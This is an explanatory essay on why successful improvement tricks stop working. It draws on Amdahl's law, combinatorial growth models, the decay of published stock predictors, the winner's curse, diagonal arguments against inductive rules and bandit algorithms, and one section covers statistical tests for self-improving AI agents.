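This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction $p$ of the running time becomes $s$ times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

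$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.8$, no amount of work on A can make the program more than five times faster, because B still takes 20 seconds.

The three successes on part A reduce the gain available from a fourth trick on A and increase the gain available from any trick that works on B. Somebody who sees only the total times would extrapolate the gains of 1.67, 1.50 and 1.33 to about 1.20. That forecast is right if the programmer continues with A but far too low if the programmer turns to B. If the programmer instead alternates between the parts once each takes 20 seconds, the gains alternate between 1.33 and 1.50 for as long as halving remains possible. The first three gains shrank because the programmer kept working on the same part.

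A trick that failed can also succeed later without being changed. If the programmer requires a gain of at least 15%, halving B fails at first because it gains only 11%, but succeeds after A has been halved because it then gains 20%. Failed tricks are therefore worth recording and retrying after a large improvement elsewhere.

Measured in seconds, though, the benefit of halving B never rises, because it saves 10 seconds at every stage. The unit should depend on what the program is for. Someone who runs it once a day cares about the seconds saved, while a researcher who runs it continuously cares about the number of runs. Halving B raises that number from 36 to 40 an hour at the start, but from 120 to 180 after the three improvements to A.

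In *Recursion Magic*, Yudkowsky gives a similar explanation of why Douglas Engelbart, who pioneered the computer mouse and planned to use tools to build better tools, did not set off runaway growth. Even if computers made people 10% better at designing computers, the tools would still not speed up most of the work.

### Improvements that combine

The stronger kind of unlocking creates possibilities that did not exist before. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the new plant varieties that breeders produce by crossing existing ones. Each successful combination can then be used in further combinations. After the light bulb, for example, inventors could make desk lamps and headlights.

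The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* puts numbers on this. It starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1% of pairs yield something useful. Researchers test every new pair in each round and add the successes to the stock. With fractions rounded down, the first six rounds go as follows:

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful ideas found | Growth in the stock |
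|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |

Each attempt has a 1% chance of success throughout. Success creates more pairs to test, so a researcher who can test only a hundred pairs a year would notice no acceleration. Growth even slows in the second round, because the first had a backlog of untested pairs. An observer who stopped there might have concluded that the field was running out of improvements. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) explain the Industrial Revolution with a related model, in which a very long period of slow change leads to a sudden takeoff with probability one, though the underlying process never changes.

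The acceleration lasts only while researchers can test every pair. At a million dollars per test, the entire output of the United States in 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests, and the seventh round offers 153 million pairs. From then on, progress depends on the resources available for testing. Weitzman's main conclusion is therefore that growth is limited less by the supply of potential ideas than by the capacity to turn them into usable ones.

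The example's weak point is its assumption that a constant 1% of combinations are useful. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked at a seminar on such models whether most combinations aren't like chicken ice cream. The model doesn't determine how the useful share changes as ideas become more complicated. If the share falls fast enough, growth can stop, and if it rises, growth can explode.

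*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) models ideas as recipes whose quality is drawn at random from the same distribution, rather than dividing them into useful and useless. Only the best recipe found so far matters. After $K$ draws, the chance that the next one beats the best is about $1/K$, whatever the distribution, so it is about 1% after a hundred draws and 0.1% after a thousand. The improver faces diminishing returns even though the supply of recipes is unlimited, because each new best is harder to beat.

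In this case, if the improver knows only which attempts set a record, one success is not evidence for or against the next. The chance that the eleventh attempt sets a record is exactly 1/11, whether or not the tenth did, because the best of the first ten is equally hard to beat whichever attempt produced it. The success rate still falls steadily with more attempts.

With an exponential distribution, which is a common type, the best quality found grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipes tried, so going from a thousand recipes to a million only doubles it. Combining ingredients can make up for this. If each of $N$ ingredients can be included or left out, there are $2^N$ recipes, about a thousand for 10 ingredients and about a million for 20, so the best quality rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. Each additional ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which gives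 an even chance that the best one is new, even late in the search, when a single new recipe almost never sets a record. This assumes that the qualities of different recipes are unrelated, which is doubtful when they share most of their ingredients.

Jones's result also depends on being able to sort through recipes using few resources. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if every test used up resources, researchers could not keep up with the number of tests needed, and progress would slow. For example, if quality follows a standard normal distribution, about one recipe in six beats a current best of 1, but fewer than one in three million beats a current best of 5.

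Patent records offer some evidence that new combinations of technologies are not running out. Examiners at the US patent office label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, analysed these codes for 1790 to 2010. Until about 1870, the number of codes grew in step with the number of patents. New codes then became much rarer, but about 60% of new patents still combined codes in a way that no earlier patent had. Jones cites a different count, in which this share rose rather than holding steady, from 50% in the nineteenth century to over 75% in recent decades.

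A new combination may be worthless, so this is evidence only about the supply of combinations. The slowdown in new codes may also be partly an artefact, because examiners apply each new code to old patents that already used the technology. The economist Songyuan Teng models the choice between making new knowledge and recombining old knowledge. In Teng's model, subsidising new knowledge raises growth in the short run, and subsidising recombination raises it in the long run.

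### Methods that stall in fields that advance

Unlocking and depletion often act on the same method at different times. A simple equation combines them. Let $P$ be the performance a method has reached, $L$ its ceiling, and $r$ a constant:

$$\text{gain per unit of effort} = r\,P\left(1-\frac{P}{L}\right)$$

The factor $P$ represents unlocking, since each gain makes the next one larger. The factor in brackets represents depletion, since it shrinks to zero as the method nears its ceiling. Together they produce an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then flattens.

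The early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where the curve will end. When performance is 1, a method with a ceiling of 100 gains 99% as much per unit of effort as it would without a ceiling, and a method with a ceiling of 1,000 gains 99.9% as much. That difference is too small for any realistic measurement to detect. By the time performance reaches 50, the first method gains only 50% as much as it would without a ceiling, while the second still gains 95%. A run of growing successes is therefore weak evidence that a method has far to go, because methods with low and high ceilings both begin that way.

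A field can keep advancing even though each method in it eventually stalls. The online notes *Scientific stagnation* quote the writer Damien Broderick, who pictured technology as a series of S-curves, with each new curve taking over as the previous one flattens. Electric light replaced candles in this way. If new methods arrive at similar intervals, the field grows exponentially when each has ten times the ceiling of the one before, but only linearly when each ceiling is higher by a fixed amount.

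Successes within a method are therefore weak evidence about whether a successor will arrive. Better evidence is how often a stalled method has given way to a better one, but there are usually few such cases. If a field has replaced its main method all three times the method stalled, the rule of succession gives a 4/5 chance that it will do so again. The rule doesn't estimate how long the replacement will take, which can be centuries. *Scientific stagnation* mentions Euclidean geometry and astronomy, which made essentially no progress between the first century BC and the Renaissance.

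### Telling exhaustion from a pause

Output per year is a poor measure of whether improvements are running out, because adding people to a field can raise output even as each person produces less. *Scientific stagnation* notes that world population grew 3.75-fold during the twentieth century. If the number of scientists had grown only that much and each had become half as productive, total output would still have risen by nearly 90%. The better measure is the gain per unit of effort, which has fallen in many industries.

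Overlap between independent searches is more informative. Suppose one team finds 20 improvements to a program and another, working separately, finds 15. If the first team also found 12 of those 15, it has probably found about 12/15 of the total, which puts the total at 25. If the overlap is only 3, the estimate is 100. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Like the Jelinski–Moranda model, it tends to underestimate how many improvements are left, since both teams find the easy ones. It also covers only improvements that present methods can find.

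An improver can detect unlocking by retrying tricks that failed before. If depletion is the only process at work, a trick that failed last year will fail again. If some of those tricks now work, recent improvements have made them possible or worthwhile. Retrying a trick that already exists takes little work, and it can reveal unlocking before the total rate of progress changes.

The number of valuable ideas per year helps to distinguish two accounts of steady growth. In an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, good ideas are rare but bring large improvements, so a constant number per year is enough for exponential growth. In Jones's combinatorial model, each good idea brings a small improvement, so the number must keep rising. Jones finds that annual patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which fits his model. Publications can also multiply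 for reasons unrelated to their value, so the rise in breakthrough patents is stronger evidence.

The theoretical case for exhaustion, which Yudkowsky sets out as the argument for an "intelligence fizzle", is based on the size of the search. In many computing problems, each further improvement in performance takes exponentially more work, so work $w$ returns only about $\log w$. With $w = 1{,}000$ the return is 6.91, and reinvesting it raises the return to just 6.915. Like the compiler, the self-improving system gains almost nothing after its first round. This follows if the system keeps searching the same space in the same way, but a new ingredient or method changes the space.

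The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl argue that new ingredients eventually make the difficulty worse. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates their point with 266 ideas, which have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, too many for any machine to test, however intelligent.

The essay also quotes a reply from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations hardly ever entered an inventor's mind. If he was right, inventors don't need to search the whole space, and its size is no obstacle as long as their judgement of what is promising keeps pace with it. According to the essay, human judgement probably can't keep pace forever. Whether it does so may differ between fields, and an improver can check by recording what share of the combinations that looked promising turned out to work. If that share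 stays steady as the number of ingredients grows, the number of useless combinations is not yet slowing the search.

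## Tricks that fail because they were copied or chosen for their success

A trick can fail even when plenty of improvements remain to be found. Other people may copy it until it no longer gives an advantage. Or it may never have worked, and the improver adopted it because a lucky measurement made it look effective.

### Why a known pattern stops paying

In Yudkowsky's argument about markets, tricks stop working because other people copy them. One of his examples is the Dow Jones share index, which used to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays until the pattern became public. Traders who know the pattern buy on Friday and sell on Monday. Their purchases raise Friday's price and their sales lower Monday's, so once enough traders join in, the profit disappears.

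A commenter called behemoth pointed out that his coin example is really about the price of a bet on the coin. After nine heads in nine flips, a contract that pays a dollar if the next flip lands heads should cost 10/11 of a dollar, or about 91 cents, because at that price the buyer breaks even on average.

Suppose traders can buy a contract on the eleventh flip before the tenth has taken place. By the rule of succession it costs 10/11 of a dollar. If the tenth flip is heads, the price rises to 11/12, and if it is tails, the price falls to 10/12. The expected price after the tenth flip is

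$$\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{11}{12}+\frac{1}{11}\times\frac{10}{12}=\frac{10}{11}$$

so the buyer has a large chance of gaining 0.8 cents, a small chance of losing 7.6 cents, and no expected profit. Each head is still evidence that the next flip will be heads, but traders can't make money from it.

The economist Paul Samuelson had proved the general result long before. Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015) concerns futures contracts, in which a buyer and a seller fix today the price of, say, wheat that will change hands on a later date $T$. As Delcey explains in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, the proof assumes that competition drives the contract's price $Y_t$ to the best forecast of the wheat price $P_T$, given the information $I_t$ that traders have at time $t$:

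$$Y_t = E[P_T \mid I_t]$$

The expected price of the contract tomorrow is then

$$E[Y_{t+1}\mid I_t] = E\big[E[P_T\mid I_{t+1}]\mid I_t\big] = E[P_T\mid I_t] = Y_t$$

The middle step is a law of probability. If traders expected to raise their forecast tomorrow, they would already have raised it today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. The price of wheat can still be predictable. If it drops after every harvest, for instance, the price of the contract already allows for the drop.

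Price changes are therefore uncorrelated with earlier ones. A trader who has profited from nine trades in a row has an expected profit of zero on the tenth, and so does one who lost on all nine. In an efficient market, where prices already reflect what traders know, past success thus predicts neither higher nor lower profit on average. The theorem covers the average gain, not the chance of a gain, so a trader who counts only wins can be misled. For example, the contract on the coin gains value ten times out of eleven but earns nothing on average.

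In Merton's *Samuelson Interview* (2018), Samuelson described three ways a price rise could relate to the next day's change. In "white noise", the rise has no bearing on the next change. In "blue noise", it makes another rise more likely, and in "red noise", less likely. (Engineers use red and blue the other way round.) He described an efficient market as white noise. In its statistical sense, "anti-inductive" fits only red noise, which would arise if traders overreacted and prices then came back.

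Another commenter asked Yudkowsky whether markets would become inductive once everyone learned that they were anti-inductive. A third replied that they would not, because knowing this gives traders no new pattern to bet on and only makes them less sure of their forecasts. That seems right, but it assumes that traders find and remove the patterns. Samuelson's theorem assumes this too, and he warned that it "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well".

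### What happened to published predictors

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested what traders do with patterns that academics publish. They collected 97 predictors of share returns from 80 studies. A predictor is a fact about a company, such as a recent rise in its share price, that had gone with higher or lower returns afterwards. For most predictors they simulated a strategy that buys the fifth of shares with the best prospects and bets against the fifth with the worst. They then compared its returns in three periods:

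| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | 27 years | 0.58% |
| From the end of those data to publication | 4.7 years | 0.40% |
| After publication | 13 years | 0.26% |

A regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns puts the fall at 26% before publication and 58% after it.

The middle period, between the end of the original data and publication, makes it possible to separate selection from copying. Researchers look at many patterns and publish the ones that did well in their data, so a published return is partly luck, and that part should disappear as soon as the data end. Widespread copying starts only after publication. Returns would have dropped to zero at the end of the data if the predictors had been pure luck, and would have held up until publication if only copying mattered. They actually fell 26%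 in the middle period and another 32 percentage points after publication. Since some traders read studies before journals print them, McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck explains and the 32 points as the least that publication explains.

Returns might also have fallen because trading became cheaper for everybody. To check, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month, and the fall after publication was still 53%. Trading in the relevant shares also increased after publication, and the remaining returns were generally lower where the shares were cheap to trade, both of which we would expect if investors were copying the predictors.

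The exact split between luck and copying is uncertain. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, note that the middle period is so short that luck could account for anywhere from 0% to 46% of published returns. Using the original results, many of which were far too strong to be accidents, they narrow luck's share to 10% to 15%. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* gives luck a larger role. It finds that the year of publication explains 30% of the variation in how much predictors decayed, which fits either account, but that the other important variables are signs of overfitting, or tailoring a rule to accidents in the data.

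*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) finds that returns on predictors explained by risk fell at least as much after publication as returns on other predictors. Copying doesn't easily explain this, because investors who learn that a return is compensation for risk have no reason to compete for it, so it should survive publication. Either the risk explanations were wrong or something besides copying lowers returns. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists other possible causes, including changes in volatility and in trading costs, and concludes that a decline alone doesn't show that copying caused it.

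Little remains of the original returns. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published predictors and found a median return of 0.48% a month up to 2005 and 0.19% since. Without the smallest companies, whose shares large investors can hardly trade, the later figure is 0.07% before trading costs.

Although predictors' returns declined, a predictor's past success was still evidence of further success. McLean and Pontiff's regression implies that a predictor that earned 1% a month in the original data went on to earn about 0.63% before publication, while one that earned 0.5% went on to earn about 0.39%. The more successful predictor lost more but stayed ahead. They also found that a predictor tended to do better after a good month or a good year.

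### The best of twenty useless tricks

Suppose an improver tests 20 tricks that do nothing, and each measurement has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The improver keeps the trick with the best result, which will be 1.87 units on average. That trick's expected gain on a fresh test is zero because it never had any effect, not because it has worn out.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The effect grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with more careful measurement. The best-scoring of 100 useless tricks shows an apparent gain of 2.51 units on average. If the improver goes back to 20 tricks but averages four tests of each, the measurement error halves, and the winner's average apparent gain also halves, to 0.93 units.

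Usually some tricks are better than others, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If the true gains have standard deviation $s$ and the errors have standard deviation $e$, both following normal distributions, the real share of the winner's lead over the average trick is, in expectation,

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

If $s$ and $e$ are both one unit, the best of 20 tricks measures 2.64 units above the average, and 1.32 of those units are real.

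Chen and Welch applied a correction of this kind to the predictors that still seemed to work after 2005. The best predictor earned 0.66% a month among larger companies. But the predictors' results varied barely more than they would by chance, so only about 8% of the variation was real. After the correction, the best predictor had an expected return of 0.06%.

Because of the selection effect, tricks chosen for their success tend to do worse when tested again, but their first success is still evidence that they work. Suppose 10 tricks out of 100 bring a real gain of two units, the other 90 bring nothing, and the improver keeps every trick whose measured gain is above 1.64. About 11 tricks pass, and about 6 of those work. On a second test, only 40% of the tricks that passed will pass again, compared with 7% of the rejected tricks. The first success was therefore strong evidence, even though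 most of the tricks that passed failed to repeat it. If all 100 tricks were known to be useless, each would have a 5% chance of passing the second test, whether or not it had passed the first.

### Habits adopted at a low point

A person who tries only one trick can make a similar mistake because of when they try it. People often take up a new habit when things are going unusually badly, and things tend to improve after such periods anyway.

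Suppose a student's weekly test scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and scores in successive weeks have a correlation of 0.5. After a score of 40, which is two standard deviations below average, the expected score for the following week is 50, or one standard deviation below, even if the student changes nothing. This *regression to the mean* happens because a very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as lasting causes, and there is no reason to expect the bad luck again. If scores follow a normal distribution, the next score has an 88% chance of being above 40, so a useless study habit that the student adopts after the bad week will probably seem to work. On average, it will seem to add ten points.

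A series of useless habits can even look like depletion. If each week's score depends only on the one before, the expected scores after the bad week are 50, 55 and 57.5. On average, a student who adopts a new habit every week would gain 10, 5 and then 2.5 points, and might conclude that the best habits came first.

Comparing each score with the previous one also makes the record anti-inductive. Suppose the student tries a useless habit every week, whether recent scores were good or bad, and counts it as a success if the score goes up. The chance of a success is 42% after a success and 58% after a failure, because a good score makes the current habit look effective but raises the baseline for the next one. The student can avoid the problem by comparing results with an average over many earlier weeks, or with the scores of students who did equally badly and changed nothing.

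### Agents that reuse one test

AI agents that revise their own instructions or code often score each change on a fixed set of problems and keep it if the score goes up. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways this goes wrong. An agent that picks the best of several candidates tends to pick a lucky one. An agent that runs many tests will eventually accept a useless change. And an agent that writes new candidates after seeing how earlier ones scored will tailor them to those problems. Using fresh problems in every round would prevent the tailoring but not the other two errors.

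Selection inflates scores more when it uses fewer problems. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions, then tested the final versions on 600 problems not used for selection. When selection used 16 problems, the final version's score on them overstated its true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

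Hu and Tang also describe how a lucky success can block later ones. A version that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and every later version has to beat that score. As with Jones's recipes, the tenth of ten equally good versions has a one-in-ten chance of beating the best so far, provided their luck is independent. Progress on the test would then slow as if the agent were running out of improvements, even though it had never found any. The results are consistent with this mechanism, but Hu and Tang did not isolate it from other causes.

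Two tests proposed in 2026 aim to stop agents from accepting useless changes. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats the decision as a series of bets. The test runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, on each remaining problem, bets half of the current stake on the new version, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins, or ten wins if there is one early loss. If the new version is no better than the old, the bets are fair at best, so the stake has no expected gain, like the price in Samuelson's proof. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty.

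That limit applies to each decision separately. An agent that tests 100 useless changes could still accept five of them on average, and the limit doesn't hold if the agent has tailored a change to the test problems. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, covers the whole run. The agent learns only whether each change passed, not its score, so the test problems can influence later changes only through the list of past decisions. The method divides a total error allowance among all the lists that could occur. With a 5% allowance, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement.

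With eight candidates per round and three changes accepted, there are about 80 million possible lists by the hundredth round. But the strength of evidence required grows very slowly with that number. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest gain the test can reliably detect in that round is only about 2.2 times as large as in the first. The method does slow the rate at which changes are accepted, because each acceptance raises the standard for the next.

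These tests clearly make the record of past success more accurate, but their benefit to the agent is less clear. In Sun and colleagues' 30 runs on a forest-classification task with 2,000 test examples, an agent that simply kept the best-scoring candidate accepted 75 useless or harmful changes, about a fifth of all those it accepted, while an agent using REUSE accepted none. Yet the true final improvement was almost the same, 7.04 percentage points without REUSE and 7.02 with it. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Selecting an agent on its own practice problems inflated its score by 33 points, from 66.7% on new problems to 100% on the practice ones. An agent selected on separate problems scored 67.3% on new ones, less than one point better.

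The evidence that useless changes do serious damage is weaker. ZayxShawn found that when no real improvement was available, an agent that kept every higher-scoring change lost up to 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang saw such a decline in exploratory runs, but not in their larger, preregistered study. Over whole runs, none of the acceptance rules they tried beat simply keeping the best scorer. They recommend a better measurement. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 problems never used for selection removes the average bias, although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

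Large test sets make the problem much smaller. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite a meta-analysis that found little substantial overfitting in a broad range of machine-learning competitions. They suggest that successful agents keep to a limited range of simple strategies, which would limit how far luck can raise the winner's score. With $N$ distinct candidates, luck adds at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations to the winner's score on average, or 5.3 for a million candidates. On a test of 10,000 problems, one standard deviation is at most half a percentage point, so the limit is about 2.6 points. On a test of 16 problems, the limit is 66 points, which is too high to rule out much.

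### An improver with no rivals

Copying matters only when success depends on being ahead of others, as in trading or competing for a prize. A change that halves a program's running time still halves it after everyone else has made the same change. Selection affects anyone who makes noisy measurements and keeps the best result, even a programmer working alone or an AI system that edits its own code in isolation.

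An improver can often tell the causes apart by retesting old tricks. A trick chosen for a lucky score scores lower on the first retest, then stays at about that level. A trick that rivals are copying does as well as before on the first retest, then gets worse as they adopt it. If improvements are running out, old tricks keep working and only new ones are harder to find. So if an improver has no rivals and its task hasn't changed, but its old tricks score lower on a retest, it should suspect the original measurements.

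## What learning algorithms get wrong when tricks stop working

An improver can't retest every old trick before each new attempt. A self-improving program usually applies a fixed rule to its record of past results, either to predict whether the next trick will work or to choose which trick to use. Mathematicians have closely studied how such rules fail when tricks stop working, and a better rule can avoid some of the failures.

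### Every rule has a sequence that defeats it

Laplace's rule of succession ignores order, so it misses a strict alternation between successes and failures. A simple fix is to keep separate counts of what followed successes and what followed failures, then apply Laplace's formula to the count that matches the latest outcome. Suppose a hundred attempts alternate, beginning with a success and ending with a failure. A success followed each of the 49 earlier failures, so the new rule gives the next attempt a 50/51 chance of working, or about 98%.

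But the new rule also has a sequence that defeats it. We can find it by turning both rules into yes-or-no predictors and always choosing the outcome that a rule doesn't predict. The first rule predicts success if successes outnumber failures so far, and failure otherwise. The record starts level, so this rule predicts failure and the first attempt succeeds. It then predicts success and the second attempt fails, which makes the record level again. The result is the alternating sequence, and the rule is wrong every time.

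The second predictor chooses whichever outcome has more often followed the latest one, and predicts failure if they are tied. The same construction gives success, success, failure, and then repeats two successes and two failures forever. A third predictor that looks at the last two outcomes would soon predict this pattern, but the construction works on that one too.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a *diagonal argument* in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's project of a formal inductive logic. Sterkenburg gives a short version in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). Given any predictor that a computer can run and that assigns a probability to each possible next outcome, another program can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. At every step, the program runs the predictor and chooses an outcome to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor never settles on the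 right answers, yet the program that generates the sequence can predict every outcome. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

An obvious response is to combine all the computable predictors. The mixture gives each predictor a starting weight, forecasts with the weighted average, and after each outcome multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it had given to that outcome. Sterkenburg measures errors by logarithmic loss, under which a forecast of one half has a loss of one bit and a confident correct forecast has a loss close to zero. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any individual predictor by at most $-\log_2 w$, where $w$ is that predictor's starting weight. If the starting weight is one in a thousand, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence.

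However, no computer can run this mixture. If one could, Putnam's construction would apply, and the mixture would lose at least one bit at every step to a predictor in its own pool. Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the mixture in 1964, and Leonid Levin developed versions that a computer can approximate, but Sterkenburg shows that those fail too, by a more general diagonal argument.

The conflict gets worse if the hypotheses are richer than sequences of successes and failures. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers rules that assign probabilities to every statement in a language containing arithmetic. If such a rule gives probability 1 to exactly the true statements of arithmetic, nobody can define it in the language of arithmetic, let alone compute it, because defining it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible in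 that language. The most natural weaker version the paper found is definable but still not computable.

A sequence designed to defeat the improver requires something that responds to the improver's forecasts, as competing traders nearly do. A slow program doesn't respond this way, so these results don't imply that improvement tricks will follow such a sequence. The alternating sequence is a more practical warning because it can arise without an opponent. If every sweeping rewrite speeds up a program but leaves messy code that makes the next attempt fail, successes and failures will alternate.

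### Choosing at random between forecasters

Putnam's construction depends on knowing the predictor's next guess. A predictor can prevent this by guessing at random. *PDE approach to the problem of online prediction with expert advice* (2017) describes the resulting game, in which the opponent knows the algorithm but not the outcome of its random draw. If the predictor guesses by tossing a fair coin, no yes-or-no sequence can make it wrong more than half the time on average.

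An improver can usually do better than a coin by drawing on several forecasting rules, known as *experts*. Start with $N$ experts, each with a weight of 1. In each round, pick one at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and copy its prediction. Then multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's 2006 book contains a theorem, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates, that limits the cost of not knowing the best expert in advance. After $T$ rounds, the expected number of errors exceeds the best expert's by at most

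$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{8}$$

The first term is the cost of taking too long to find the best expert, and the second is the cost of overreacting to single errors. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ balances the two and gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

For two experts and 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 19 extra errors, and each error reduces an expert's weight by about 7%. With a million experts, the limit rises only to 83. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), this limit holds for every sequence, on average over the algorithm's own random choices.

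Suppose one expert always predicts that the latest result will repeat and the other that it will reverse. After the first round, the first expert is always right if the tricks keep working, and the second is always right if they alternate between working and failing. The algorithm makes about ten errors in 1,000 rounds in either case, so an improver need not decide beforehand whether success is a good or bad sign. A predictor that doesn't randomize can't guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the better expert. If every result is the opposite of what it predicts, it makes 1,000 errors, while the better of two experts who always disagree makes at most 500.

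The guarantee is useful only if at least one expert predicts well. If the results are coin tosses, each expert makes about 500 mistakes, and so does the algorithm. The algorithm may also miss a pattern that none of the experts can predict, such as two successes followed by two failures.

### The policy of expecting the reverse

*Counter-induction* is the policy of always expecting the reverse of what has usually happened. Hardly anyone follows it consistently, but philosophers discuss it because it appears to justify itself in the same way induction does.

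The philosopher Max Black argued that an inductive rule can support itself. One such rule is that if most examined cases have turned out a certain way, the next will too. This rule has succeeded in most cases, so according to the rule, it will probably succeed next time. In *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, Salmon (1957) constructed a matching argument for the opposite rule, counter-induction. Counter-induction has failed in most cases, so according to that rule, it will probably succeed next time. Followers of either rule can therefore cite the same facts to support it, although the two rules make opposite predictions.

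Black's defence was that examining more cases of the rule's use is a real test, because the rule might have failed in them. If failures would have counted against the rule, successes must count in its favour. Salmon replied that this assumes what it sets out to prove. A success counts in a rule's favour only if past success is evidence of future success, and somebody who doubts that might take a long run of successes as a sign that the rule is "running out of luck". Neither argument gives a neutral person a reason to choose the rule it supports.

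Salmon gave a better reason to prefer induction, based on long-run results. Suppose the share of tricks that work settles at 80%. If an inductive improver uses the share observed so far as the estimate, that estimate will get as close to 80% as desired. A counter-inductive improver who uses one minus that share will approach 20%, and more evidence will never correct the error. The two policies agree in the long run only if the share settles at one half. (With three possible outcomes, one minus each share gives estimates that add up to 2, so the counter-inductive policy needs a more careful definition, but Salmon notes that consistent versions exist.) Induction has this advantage only if the share settles at all, and the argument puts no limit on how long that will take.

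The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that induction will work if any method does. If a clairvoyant's predictions kept coming true, anyone who counted them would learn by induction to trust the clairvoyant. Likewise, the counter-inductive rule "expect the reverse of the last result" is always right on an alternating sequence, and anyone who counts its successes will adopt it by induction.

Sterkenburg considers Reichenbach's version of the argument unconvincing, but notes that a modern version, Gerhard Schurz's *meta-induction*, uses the theorems about weighting experts. These theorems improve on Reichenbach's argument by giving a bound that holds after any number of rounds, without assuming that success rates converge. But they guarantee good performance only relative to a chosen set of experts, whereas Reichenbach hoped to cover every method.

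The belief that tricks of a certain kind stop working also comes from induction. A programmer may have seen the sixth trick fail in each of ten projects. If she expects it to fail in the next project, even though the first five tricks have just worked there, she is generalizing from the earlier ten.

A consistent counter-inductive reasoner could not use that experience in the same way. After seeing the same ten projects, such a person would expect the sixth trick in the next project to succeed. So justified pessimism about a kind of trick depends on trusting its past record. Black had pointed out that people learn from an early age when it is safe to generalize. Salmon answered that they, or the people who taught them, learned this by induction too.

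### Tricks that pay less with each use

An improver has to choose where to put effort as well as make forecasts. The theorem about experts compares them on the results that actually occurred, but the choice of trick can change those results, because using a trick may reduce what it yields next time.

Computer scientists study such choices as *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each round the chooser uses one of several options and sees only that option's payoff. In the standard version, an option's average payoff never changes. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) introduced a very simple model of depletion, in which the average payoff falls as the option is used, just as an advertisement loses its effect on someone who keeps seeing it.

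Suppose trick A yields gains of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on its first six uses, while trick B always yields 3. The improver has six rounds, knows what B yields, and starts with A. If it keeps using A as long as A's average gain so far is above 3, it uses A in all six rounds, because the average falls from 8 to 6, 4.7, 3.75 and 3.1, and drops below 3, to 2.6, only after the sixth. If it instead compares only A's latest gain with 3, it switches to B after the third use, which yields 2.

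| Rule | Uses of A | Uses of B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible choices | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Follow the latest gain | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| Follow the average gain | 6 | 0 | 15.75 |

The larger the early gain, the worse the averaging rule does. If A yielded 100 on its first use and nothing afterwards, its average would stay above 3 for 33 uses, so the averaging rule would waste 33 rounds before switching, while the rule that follows the latest gain would waste one.

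Levine and colleagues simulated a similar case over 30,000 rounds. One option always gave an average reward of 0.5, and the other gave 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 after that. The second option's overall average would fall to 0.5 only after 37,500 uses at the lower reward, but only 22,500 rounds remained. In all 100 comparisons, their rule, which averages only recent rewards, beat a standard rule that uses the whole record.

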